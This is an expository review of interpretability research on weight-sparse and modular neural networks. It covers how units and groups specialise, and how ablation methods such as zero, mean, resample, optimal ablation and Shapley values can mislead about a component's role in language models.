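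These results are a problem for the pruning method rather than for sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the circuits would also have been larger, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The string-closing circuit is better supported than an unchecked pruning result because Gao and colleagues spent about a day studying it and tested their descriptions of its nodes with activation patching.

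### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) took single weights and looked for a short description of when each one matters on text similar to the model's training data. They did this without choosing tasks or pruning circuits.

The researchers first set a weight to zero and found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that returns true at some positions and false at others. For example, a rule might return true whenever the current token is a number.

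A good rule should include the places where the weight matters and exclude the places where it doesn't. Let CE₀ be the intact model's prediction error, and ΔCE the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. CE_f is the error when the weight works only where rule f is true, and CE_not-f is the error when it works only where f is false. The two tests are

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_not-f − CE₀) / ΔCE

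Suppose the intact model's error is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. Keeping the weight only on numbers gives an error of 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Keeping it everywhere except on numbers gives an error of 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which here is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a score of at least 0.75.

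A rule that is always true would get a perfect score, since its recovery is 1 and its inverse is 0. Any rule that was true at more than half of the positions was therefore rejected. A rule that picks positions at random scores about the share of positions it picks, so this limit keeps its score to at most about 0.5.

They then scored each weight's best rule on text that the language model had not seen. In the strictest test, they used ten new samples and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

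| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The sparse model had about six times the share of interpretable weights that the other had. Gao and colleagues' model and Pythia-70m differ in other ways besides sparsity, including the kind of text they were trained on.

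Measurement may explain part of the gap. A dense model spreads its computation across many more weights, so removing one usually changes the predictions very little, and a rule is hard to confirm when the effect is close to the noise. The dense models had hardly any weights with large effects, whereas about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test. But the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, so easier detection is probably not the whole explanation.

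Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed. Some of these may have a clear role that the rules could not express. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the chance of a closing mark while the string is still open. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, but one that could also use earlier tokens, up to eight back, scored 0.83. The rules also cannot easily express meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

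The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases. To see how weights combine, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a few neurons in detail. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active on numbers and has nine non-zero incoming weights. Different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits, so the neuron has one general role made up of several narrower ones.

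A neuron in Drori's sparse model is active on verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 non-zero incoming weights, and the 20 strongest fall into five groups:

- six raise its activation on verbs of speech
- three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed"
- one lowers it on "would" and "could"
- seven respond to punctuation
- three respond to other specific words or patterns

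The second group resembles the inhibitory weights of the car detector in InceptionV1, which keep the detector from responding to parts in the wrong arrangement. A specialised neuron can therefore need connections with quite different roles, and keeping only one kind would make it less selective.

### Adding sparse connections afterwards

Some researchers have tried to get small circuits from ordinary dense models, without the cost of training a sparse one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a dense weight matrix W with two matrices whose product is close to it:

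W ≈ AB

A and B are both mostly zeros. Between them is a new set of units, each of which reads from and writes to limited sets of the original inputs and outputs, respectively. Yan and colleagues applied this method to one matrix in each of several language models, the largest being Qwen3.5-27B, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the blocks of GPT-2 Small.

At the same task performance, circuits made of these new units had fewer connections than circuits from a transcoder. A control experiment tested whether sparse connections were responsible by splitting a matrix from GPT-2 Small into two dense factors that reproduced it exactly, and the resulting circuits needed more connections. In this case, the smaller circuits come from a new way of writing down nearly the same computation, since nobody trained the original model to have specialised units.

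The non-zero weights in the full GPT-2 Small were then adjusted with more training. The resulting model had a prediction error of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. It used 20.6 million tokens of text, whereas the model trained from scratch used 2.9 billion.

However, not all the new units were specialised. Yan and colleagues inspected six high-ranking units in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to grammar or names. The researchers caution against assuming that every unit is monosemantic or works independently.

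Another option is to make only part of a model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a method that reduces the number of connections between positions in a trained transformer's attention layers without increasing its prediction error. The paper leaves open whether encouraging sparsity in the same way from the start of training would produce simpler circuits.

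Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple translators between their activations. In the sparse model, they changed the node that records quotation-mark type from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model thus contains information like that in the sparse node, but spread across many dimensions.

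### Few connections or few active neurons?

Neurons can also become specialised when they have many connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active at once and left the weights dense. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active keep their activations at each position. Every neuron can read from and write to all 256 dimensions of the residual stream.

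Specialisation was measured by having a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activate it most, then use the description to pick out other passages that activate it. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At most eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| No limit, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| No limit, same prediction error | 1,024 | 0.605 |

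The first two models differ only in the limit on activity, so extra width accounts for little of the improvement. The circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons. In 14 of 15 examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to its prediction.

This makes it harder to attribute the specialised neurons in Gao and colleagues' models to their having few connections, because those models also had a limit on activity, although a much looser one. About a quarter of the activations at each point could be non-zero. They found that some limit on activity helped, but too strict a limit hurt. They also found that with sparse weights, more neurons could be active before becoming polysemantic, so the two kinds of sparsity seem to support each other.

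Yan and colleagues trained a GPT-2 from scratch with sparse weights but no limit on activity. On two of their four tasks, removing the model's circuit for the task did little harm or even improved performance, so the circuit did not capture what the model depended on. This is only weak evidence against weight sparsity by itself, because about a third of the model's weights were non-zero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

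Korznikov and colleagues also showed how specialised neurons can become polysemantic. They trained a dense MLP layer to imitate their sparse one. Each neuron in the dense copy combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, mixing their weights.

A polysemantic neuron can still have a clear use in a particular task. Arora and colleagues found that a computation in an ordinary dense model can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The triangle suggests how this is possible. Both of its units are polysemantic, but the network recovers a feature without error when no other feature is on. A circuit for one task can use a polysemantic neuron with little interference if the features that share the neuron rarely occur together.

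## Does dividing a network into parts make the parts specialise?

Weight-sparse training leaves each unit with few connections. A designer can also divide a network into groups, so that units connect freely within their group but rarely or never to other groups. The units in a group then share a limited set of inputs and can directly affect only a limited set of later units. In image networks, such groups often specialise. But in small networks built to test this, two groups specialised clearly only when they had almost no connections between them.

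### Branches in image networks

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, on two graphics chips. To make this efficient, they split its first two layers into two streams that could not exchange information. Both streams received the same images, and nothing in the design gave them different jobs. After training, one stream's first layer contained detectors for black-and-white edges and stripes, while the other's contained detectors for broad areas of colour.

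*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that this split reappears whenever researchers retrain AlexNet. It also appears in other networks whose early layers have two streams, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. The split does not depend on the random starting weights. But the two streams start out interchangeable, so those weights must decide which one gets colour, much as they decide which of two similar units takes on which role. In AlexNet's later layers, Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters but could not be confident that the pattern was more than noise.

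InceptionV1, the network with the car detector, has nine blocks of four parallel branches. The branches in a block cannot use one another's results until the end of the block, where the network joins their outputs. The clearest specialisation was in the smallest branch of each block, whose units read a 5 × 5 patch:

| Layer | Size of the 5 × 5 branch | What gathered there |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 32 of 256 channels | all 9 detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour |
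| mixed3b | 96 of 480 channels | all 30 detectors for curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes |
| mixed4a | not counted | apparently complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry |

If each kind of detector were equally likely to occupy any channel in its layer, the first of the nine colour-related detectors in mixed3a would have a 32/256 chance of landing in the 5 × 5 branch, the second a 31/255 chance, and so on. The chance that all nine land there is about 1 in 400 million. For the 30 curve-related detectors, the corresponding chance is below 1 in 10²⁰. The researchers chose these categories after looking at the branches, which makes coincidences easier to find, but not by nearly enough to explain odds this small.

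The test rules out random placement, but the size of the patch might matter more than the separation. The other branches read 3 × 3 patches or single positions, and curves may be easier to detect in a larger patch. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar features, yet the 5 × 5 branch has no curve detectors in mixed3a and no colour detectors in mixed3b. AlexNet is better evidence on this point because its two streams used patches of the same size.

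Their explanation is a feedback loop during training. If the first half of a branch happens to contain a few extra detectors for curve fragments, the second half can build curve detectors more easily than other branches can. The error signals from those curve detectors then lead the first half to form more fragment detectors. They did not test this intuition. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) gives a preliminary mathematical account of why branches specialise even when no routing function assigns inputs to them.

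The same groupings exist in networks without branches. Voss and colleagues studied the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which are undivided. They used singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a matrix, to see which units tend to connect to the same partners. The strongest pattern separated colour from black-and-white, and the second separated fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a network with more than two branches would also divide by fineness, and a small network with four branches did. It had one branch for fine black-and-white detail, one for medium and mostly black-and-white detail, one for medium colour and one for coarse colour. Branching therefore seems to separate groups that would have formed anyway.

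Branches specialise only partially. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, searched later layers for features and found many animal-related ones concentrated in the 5 × 5 branches. In layer mixed4d, the 5 × 5 branch accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of a typical animal-part feature, with channels in other branches supplying the rest. These are selected examples, so they indicate a tendency but don't show how common it is.

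### Two modules joined by a few links

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks in which they could vary how separate the parts were, which nobody did with the branches of AlexNet or InceptionV1. Each network had two modules of 25 recurrent units. Every unit connected to every other unit in its module, but only a fraction p of the 625 possible links in each direction between the modules existed.

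Each module received a different handwritten digit, and the task required the modules to communicate. In one version, the network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. For a 0 and a 3, the answer is 3. The networks also learned the reverse version, which kept the task balanced. To determine whether its own digit is the answer, a module needs only one bit of information about the other digit, namely whether it is odd or even. The task therefore allows an almost perfect division of labour, in which each module identifies its own digit and uses only that one bit about the other.

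Béna and Goodman measured the separation of the wiring with modularity, Q. It is the share of connections that fall inside modules, minus the share that would fall there if the same connections were placed at random. For every internal connection there are p connections between modules, so the internal share is 1/(1 + p). With two equal modules, the random share is 1/2. This gives

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

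| Share of possible links, p | Links in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 625 | 0 |
| 50% | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 10% | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 1% | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.16% | 1 | 0.498 |

To measure whether a module had specialised, they compared how strongly its activity was related to each digit. They did this in three ways:

- **Probing (retraining).** They froze the trained network and trained a new classifier to identify each digit from one module's activity.
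- **Ablation.** They trained a single classifier to identify the digits from both modules together, then silenced one module and measured the loss of accuracy for each digit.
- **Correlation.** They kept one digit fixed while the other varied, and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

Each result is rescaled so that 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 46% of the time. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are (0.91 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.9 and (0.46 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.4. The module's specialisation is the first score minus the second, 0.5. The other module's specialisation is calculated with the digits in the same order, so if it prefers its own digit equally strongly, its difference is −0.5. The network's score is half the distance between the two differences, (0.5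 − (−0.5))/2 = 0.5.

All three measures of specialisation stayed low at values of Q that researchers would normally call highly modular, including some above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. The rise looks sharp partly because cutting the links from 62 to 1 raises Q by less than 0.1. On a logarithmic scale of p, the change was more gradual. An earlier version of the paper also reported that separate wiring does not guarantee specialised functions unless the separation is extreme.

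A few links are enough to mix the modules because the dense wiring inside each module spreads incoming signals. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) proposes that separate wiring produces separate functions only if chains of connections also stay within the modules. With a single link between two dense modules, any unit in the first can reach any unit in the second in three steps: to the link's starting unit, across the link, and on to the target. But all of that influence passes through one number at each time step. With 62 links, a module can receive far more than the one bit it needs.

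At p = 10%, a unit has about 25 incoming connections from its own module and two or three from the other, so more than 90% of its direct input comes from its own module. Yet a unit's module is a poor predictor of which digit its activity represents. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, also warns that building a network from modules does not guarantee that they specialise.

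### Task, resources and timing

In the 2025 version, specialisation also depended on factors other than the number of links, including the task. When the two digits were often the same, so that knowing one helped to predict the other, the modules did not specialise. They specialised more when their inputs came from different sets of characters, since learning to recognise one set helped less with the other.

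Limited resources encouraged specialisation, but the resource that mattered most depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the main factor was the number of links between modules, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mostly on module size, appearing when a module became too small to recognise both digits alone. A narrow layer of five units before the output also increased specialisation.

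Modules also specialised more when they fed a shared output layer than when they had separate outputs and the more confident module decided the answer. With separate outputs, one module often became the main source of the answer and represented both digits, while the other supplied it with context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably also a form of specialisation, though their measures score it as a lack of specialisation. The measures track what can be read about the digits from each module, but none of them tests how the module affects the network's own answer.

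Specialisation also changed from moment to moment. When the digits stayed constant and the modules had many links, specialisation dropped as soon as communication began and then levelled off. When fresh noise obscured the digits at every step, specialisation kept falling, presumably because each new exchange brought useful information. In another experiment, the digits emerged from noise at random times. If only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialise on it. Once both were visible, each module favoured its own digit for a while before its specialisation faded. A module could therefore represent different things at different times without any change in its weights.

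These networks are tiny, with two modules and one kind of task, and larger networks might behave differently. Q may also be a poor measure of the separation that matters.

### Specialised groups without imposed separation

A training objective can make groups of units specialise even when their connections are unrestricted. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, assigned the units of a recurrent network to two groups but let any unit connect to any other and to both outputs. They then added a penalty for mutual information between the groups, a measure of how much one group's activity reveals about the other's.

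In their first task, 40 units had to remember two independent on-off values, each set by brief pulses. If each group stores one value, neither group reveals anything about the other, and the mutual information is zero. If both groups store both values, it is two bits. The network minimised

total loss = task error + λ₁ · (size of the weights) + λ₂ · (estimated mutual information)

where the λs set the strength of the penalties. A second network supplied the estimate by learning to distinguish real pairs of group activity from shuffled ones. It trained for 20 steps for every step of the main network, so that its estimate kept up.

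With the penalty, the groups tended to divide the two values between them. The average score was 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it, on a scale from 0 (both groups correlate equally with both outputs) to 1 (each group correlates with only one). All 20 networks of each kind learned the task, and the published version of *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports no significant difference in error between the two kinds.

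The penalty did not always have the intended effect. In half of the runs, the weights showed no clear division into two groups. In the example that Tomoda and colleagues describe, one group stored both values while the other produced little except noise. This satisfies the penalty because noise carries no information about the other group, but the noisy group has not specialised in anything.

A second task was to separate two chaotic signals that had been added together, using 100 gated recurrent units. Here the researchers could compare the modularity of the units' activity with the modularity of their weights:

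| Training | Modularity of activity | Modularity of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Mutual-information penalty only | 0.380 | 0.013 |

Without the penalty on large weights, the groups' activity was just as separate, but the separation was barely visible in the weights. The weight measure ignores signs, so it would not detect when the effects of strong connections between the groups cancel out.

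In both tasks, modularity rose sooner in the activity than in the weights. Tomoda and colleagues suggest that specialised activity probably drives the later changes in the weights. But training changes activity only by changing weights, so the early separation in activity must have depended on weight changes that were too small or scattered for the measure to detect.

In a follow-up study, *Mutual information minimization enhances noise robustness and induces fault containment*, Tomoda and Yamaguti (2026) tested whether the outputs depended on different groups. They trained new networks to separate the signals, then silenced up to 20 of the 50 units in one group. They scored each output by R², the share of the signal's variation that it reproduced. In networks trained with the mutual-information penalty, silencing 20 units in the group more closely related to an output lowered that output's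 R² more than silencing 20 in the other group, by 0.88 for one signal and 0.21 for the other. Without the penalty, the differences were 0.04 and 0.01. These figures cover only networks that performed the task almost perfectly, which were 21 of the 107 trained with the penalty and 36 of the 50 trained without it.

Competition is another way to make groups specialise. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) compared two ways of dividing 512-unit layers in an image classifier into groups. One encouraged the weights to cluster within groups, which lowered accuracy and did not give the groups meaningful roles. The other left the weights unconstrained but let only the most active group respond to each image. The training objective rewarded a clear winner for each image. It also rewarded roughly equal use of the groups, because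 otherwise one group could win every time.

The competing groups came to handle related kinds of image, such as dogs or vehicles, although the objective for choosing groups did not use the image labels. Classes from the same broad category went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. When all the groups stayed active during training, they still developed preferences for certain classes, but they did not work well without one another.

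### Functions that no group of units contains

A network can keep two functions separate even if every group of units contributes to both. Suppose one unit carries A + B and another carries A − B, where A and B are two signals. Removing either unit damages both signals. But their sum is 2A and their difference is 2B, so removing the direction that carries the sum would delete A and leave B intact.

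Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They focused on two tasks with little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored each division of the network by whether removing one part harmed only the first task and removing the other harmed only the second.

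In networks that used softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, separate groups of units scored 0.59. In networks with tanh units, groups of units scored 0.00, and a search for better groups raised this only to 0.08. Dividing the activity along new directions at right angles to one another scored 0.37, and allowing other angles raised the score to 0.47. The method chooses directions that separate the tasks, but the scores come from ablations on held-out data. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports modular organisation in networks without built-in modules.

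Béna and Goodman acknowledge that they measured only the two modules they had wired, so they could have missed specialised structures that cross the boundary between them. Examining the activity of single units might not have revealed those structures either. In the tanh networks, about 30% of the units seemed specialised for one of the two tasks, because most of the variation in their activity came from that task. But when Saha and colleagues removed the units that favoured one task, performance on the other task fell enough to cancel out any selective effect.

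## What does removing a unit reveal, and when does it mislead?

The units' activity was misleading in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, and ablation corrected this because it tests how a unit affects the output. But the result of an ablation also depends on which value replaces the unit's activation and how the remaining units respond.

### What to put in the unit's place

Later units always receive some number from an ablated unit, and the experimenter has to choose it. Suppose a unit h has an activation of 2 on three inputs and 6 on a fourth. It feeds two ReLU units, and the network's output is

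y = ReLU(h − 4) + 2 · ReLU(1 − h)

The intact network outputs 0 on the first three inputs and 2 on the fourth. The second ReLU unit never turns on, because h never falls below 1. The table shows what happens when different values replace h.

| Replacement for h | Output | Average squared change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | always 2 | 3 |
| Mean activation (3) | always 0 | 1 |
| Activation on a randomly chosen input | 0 three times in four, otherwise 2 | 1.5 |
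| Best constant (4.5) | always 0.5 | 0.75 |

Zero ablation sets a unit's output to zero, which has the same effect as cutting its outgoing connections. This makes sense for a ReLU unit that is usually off. Here, though, it does the most damage, because the zero turns on another ReLU unit that plays no part in the network's normal work. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that an unusual zero can act as a strong signal to later units.

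Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its mean, which tests what happens when the unit carries no information about the current input. The mean may be a value that the unit never takes, like the 3 in this example. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another input, so it tests the effect of a realistic value that may be wrong for the current input.

The last row of the table is optimal ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced it to measure how well the rest of the network can perform without the unit's information. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture's average damage can't be lower than that of its best constant. In the example, losing the information in h causes damage of 0.75, and any further damage comes from the replacement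 value.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage that the other three methods did to a typical component on this task therefore came from the replacement value.

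Researchers disagree about which of the simpler methods is best. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument for resampling on the grounds that both zeros and means take a network too far from activations that actually occur. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that replacing activations with their means did more damage to an image classifier than replacing them with zeros, perhaps because zero is a common activation for ReLU units. One precaution is to try more than one method, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

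Resampling becomes more precise when the experimenter chooses the other input deliberately, as in activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Replacing a component's activation with its activation on "The Louvre is in" tests whether the component helps to identify the landmark. A component that only registers that the text is English should have about the same activation on both prompts, so the swap hardly affects it. Zero ablation would disrupt that component as well as one that identifies the landmark.

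### Necessary or sufficient?

Researchers can swap a unit's activations between a normal run and a run on the contrasting prompt. Putting the contrasting activation into the normal run tests whether the unit's normal activation is necessary for the behaviour. Putting the normal activation into the contrasting run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that these tests can give opposite results. In each circuit, units A and B feed an output unit, C. Both A and B are on for the normal prompt and off for the contrasting one.

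| C turns on when | Switching A off in the normal run | Switching A on in the contrasting run |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B are on | C turns off, so A is necessary | C stays off, so A is not sufficient |
| A or B is on | C stays on, so A is not necessary | C turns on, so A is sufficient |

A unit that is sufficient to restore a prediction may still depend on other units. In another of their invented examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Although the head is necessary in a normal run, restoring the neuron's normal activation on a contrasting prompt is enough to bring back "Prize", because that activation already reflects what the head copied.

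### Two units that each look useless

When either A or B can turn C on, the two units are redundant. If both are active, removing either one leaves C on, but removing both turns it off. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing a unit with no connection to C would give the same result. The short-range number units in the LSTM were hard to find because they compensated for one another in this way.

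The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids this problem by considering every combination of units. Let v(S) be the output when only the units in set S are intact. Now restore the units one at a time and record how much each one changes the output. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

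where S is the set of units already restored when unit i's turn comes. Two units have only two orders:

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.5, which add up to the whole output. D has a value of 0 because it never changes the output, so the Shapley value distinguishes a redundant unit from a useless one.

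However, the Shapley value does not distinguish redundant units from units that are both necessary. If C needs both A and B, the first unit restored adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each again has a value of 0.5. Single ablations do distinguish the two cases, because removing either unit reduces the output to 0 only when both are necessary.

Redundant units also split the credit, so each gets a small share. If any one of ten units is enough to turn C on, each has a value of 0.1. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the strings in an orchestra. Each player has a small value because the others can cover for a missing one, but the piece suffers badly if the whole section is missing.

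### A nearly silent unit that matters

Fakhar and colleagues wanted to know how well a unit's activity reveals its contribution to the output. They calculated each unit's Shapley value for the output at every moment, which gave them a curve they could compare with the unit's activity.

In the first example, one unit received 30 sine waves of various frequencies and amplitudes. When the unit only added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When the unit doubled the sum, each contribution had the same shape as its wave but was twice as large. When the unit passed the sum through a tanh function, the contributions had different shapes from the waves, because the effect of each wave depended on the others.

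For example, suppose a unit applies tanh to the sum of two inputs, and the first is 0.5. If the second is 0, the first contributes tanh(0.5), or 0.46. If the second is 3, tanh has almost levelled off, so adding the first input last changes the output by only 0.003. Averaging this with the 0.46 from adding it first gives a contribution of 0.23, half as much as when the second input is 0.

Fakhar and colleagues then studied an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the weights into the output and the random internal connections stay fixed. They trained a network of 36 units to predict a chaotic sequence of numbers, then had it continue the sequence using its own output as input. Because 36 units can be ordered in about 4 × 10⁴¹ ways, they estimated the Shapley values from a random sample of orders.

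Unit 32 looked almost silent next to the other units, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it contributed heavily to the output. Fakhar and colleagues attribute this to what happens to the signal after it leaves the unit. The output layer can magnify a weak signal. For example, an activation of 0.007 multiplied by a weight of 100 adds 0.7 to the output. The other units also transform the signal as it circulates through the network.

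Some of their other results support this explanation. The unit with the largest output weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, while the unit with the smallest output weight had the reverse. The pattern recurred in 50 runs with different random seeds. In another comparison, three units had very similar activity, but activity and contribution were positively correlated in one unit, negatively correlated in another and uncorrelated in the third.

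Unit 32 is the opposite of h1[13], the highly active unit whose effects on one output nearly cancelled, but the two results come from different kinds of measurement. Fakhar and colleagues removed units by cutting all their connections, and retrained the output weights after each removal to keep the network stable. The contributions they measured therefore describe what a unit adds to a network that has partly adjusted to losing other units. They report that the retraining did not affect the overall pattern.

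### How language models make up for a loss

Language models can compensate for a missing component without retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top word, and the total effect, which is how much that score changes after resample ablation of the layer.

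In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be larger because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. When one attention layer was removed, a later one often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

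Researchers had suggested that the ability to compensate for ablation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. But McGrath and colleagues' model had been trained without dropout, and no part of it would be ablated in normal use. The compensation may therefore be a by-product of something else.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is removed, using ordinary text and several families of models. For example, if a head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found this "self-repair" was common in later layers but incomplete. It also varied widely from word to word, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

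Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the stream is (6, 4), where the first number supports the correct word and one head supplies 3 of the 6. The stream's length is 7.2, so the word's score is 6/7.2 = 0.83, and the head's direct effect is 3/7.2 = 0.42. Removing the head leaves (3, 4), which has length 5, so the score becomes 3/5 = 0.60. The score falls by 0.23 instead of 0.42, although no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this figure rough.

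They also found neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. When the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. This can be mistaken for the neuron compensating for the loss. Attention heads can also cancel earlier output in this way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two such heads account for 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 Small when the three heads that copy the correct name in prompts about Mary and John are removed.

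### Finding the backups

Other heads in GPT-2 Small act more like real backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three name-copying heads and found that the correct name's lead over the wrong one changed by only 0.28, from 2.57. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads that help copy the name when the main three are missing. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

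Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring the effect of removing each head from the intact model, then measuring it again with the main heads already removed. Removing a backup has a larger effect the second time. In the earlier example, removing A has an effect of 0 in the intact network and 1 once B is gone. Removing the unconnected unit D has an effect of 0 both times. They proved that measuring single units in an intact network can give identical results for a silent backup and an irrelevant unit.

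Their method scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads instead of the main ones, choosing sets whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The method therefore finds backups for main heads that a researcher has already identified, but it can't find the main heads itself.

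The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until another one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already present in the intact model. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal from these core neurons gradually and measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct verdict. Most followed a straight line:

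E = own + γλ

Here E is the later unit's contribution. The strength of the core signal, λ, is 1 in the intact model, −1 when the core neurons have their activations from the opposite version of the statement, and 0 halfway between. The slope, γ, is negative for counterweights, Ahmad and colleagues' term for units that work against the core neurons.

Suppose a counterweight has an own value of 0.2 and a slope of −1. It lowers the correct verdict's score by 0.8 in the intact model, but raises it by 0.2 at the halfway point and by 1.2 at λ = −1. It follows the same rule throughout, although it seems to start compensating when the core signal disappears. A counterweight with the same slope and an own value of 1 would look like a silent backup, because it would contribute 0 in the intact model and 1 at the halfway point.

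Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and similar components, of which 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name-copying task also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. This may be because removing a signal usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping in an opposite signal does not have to.

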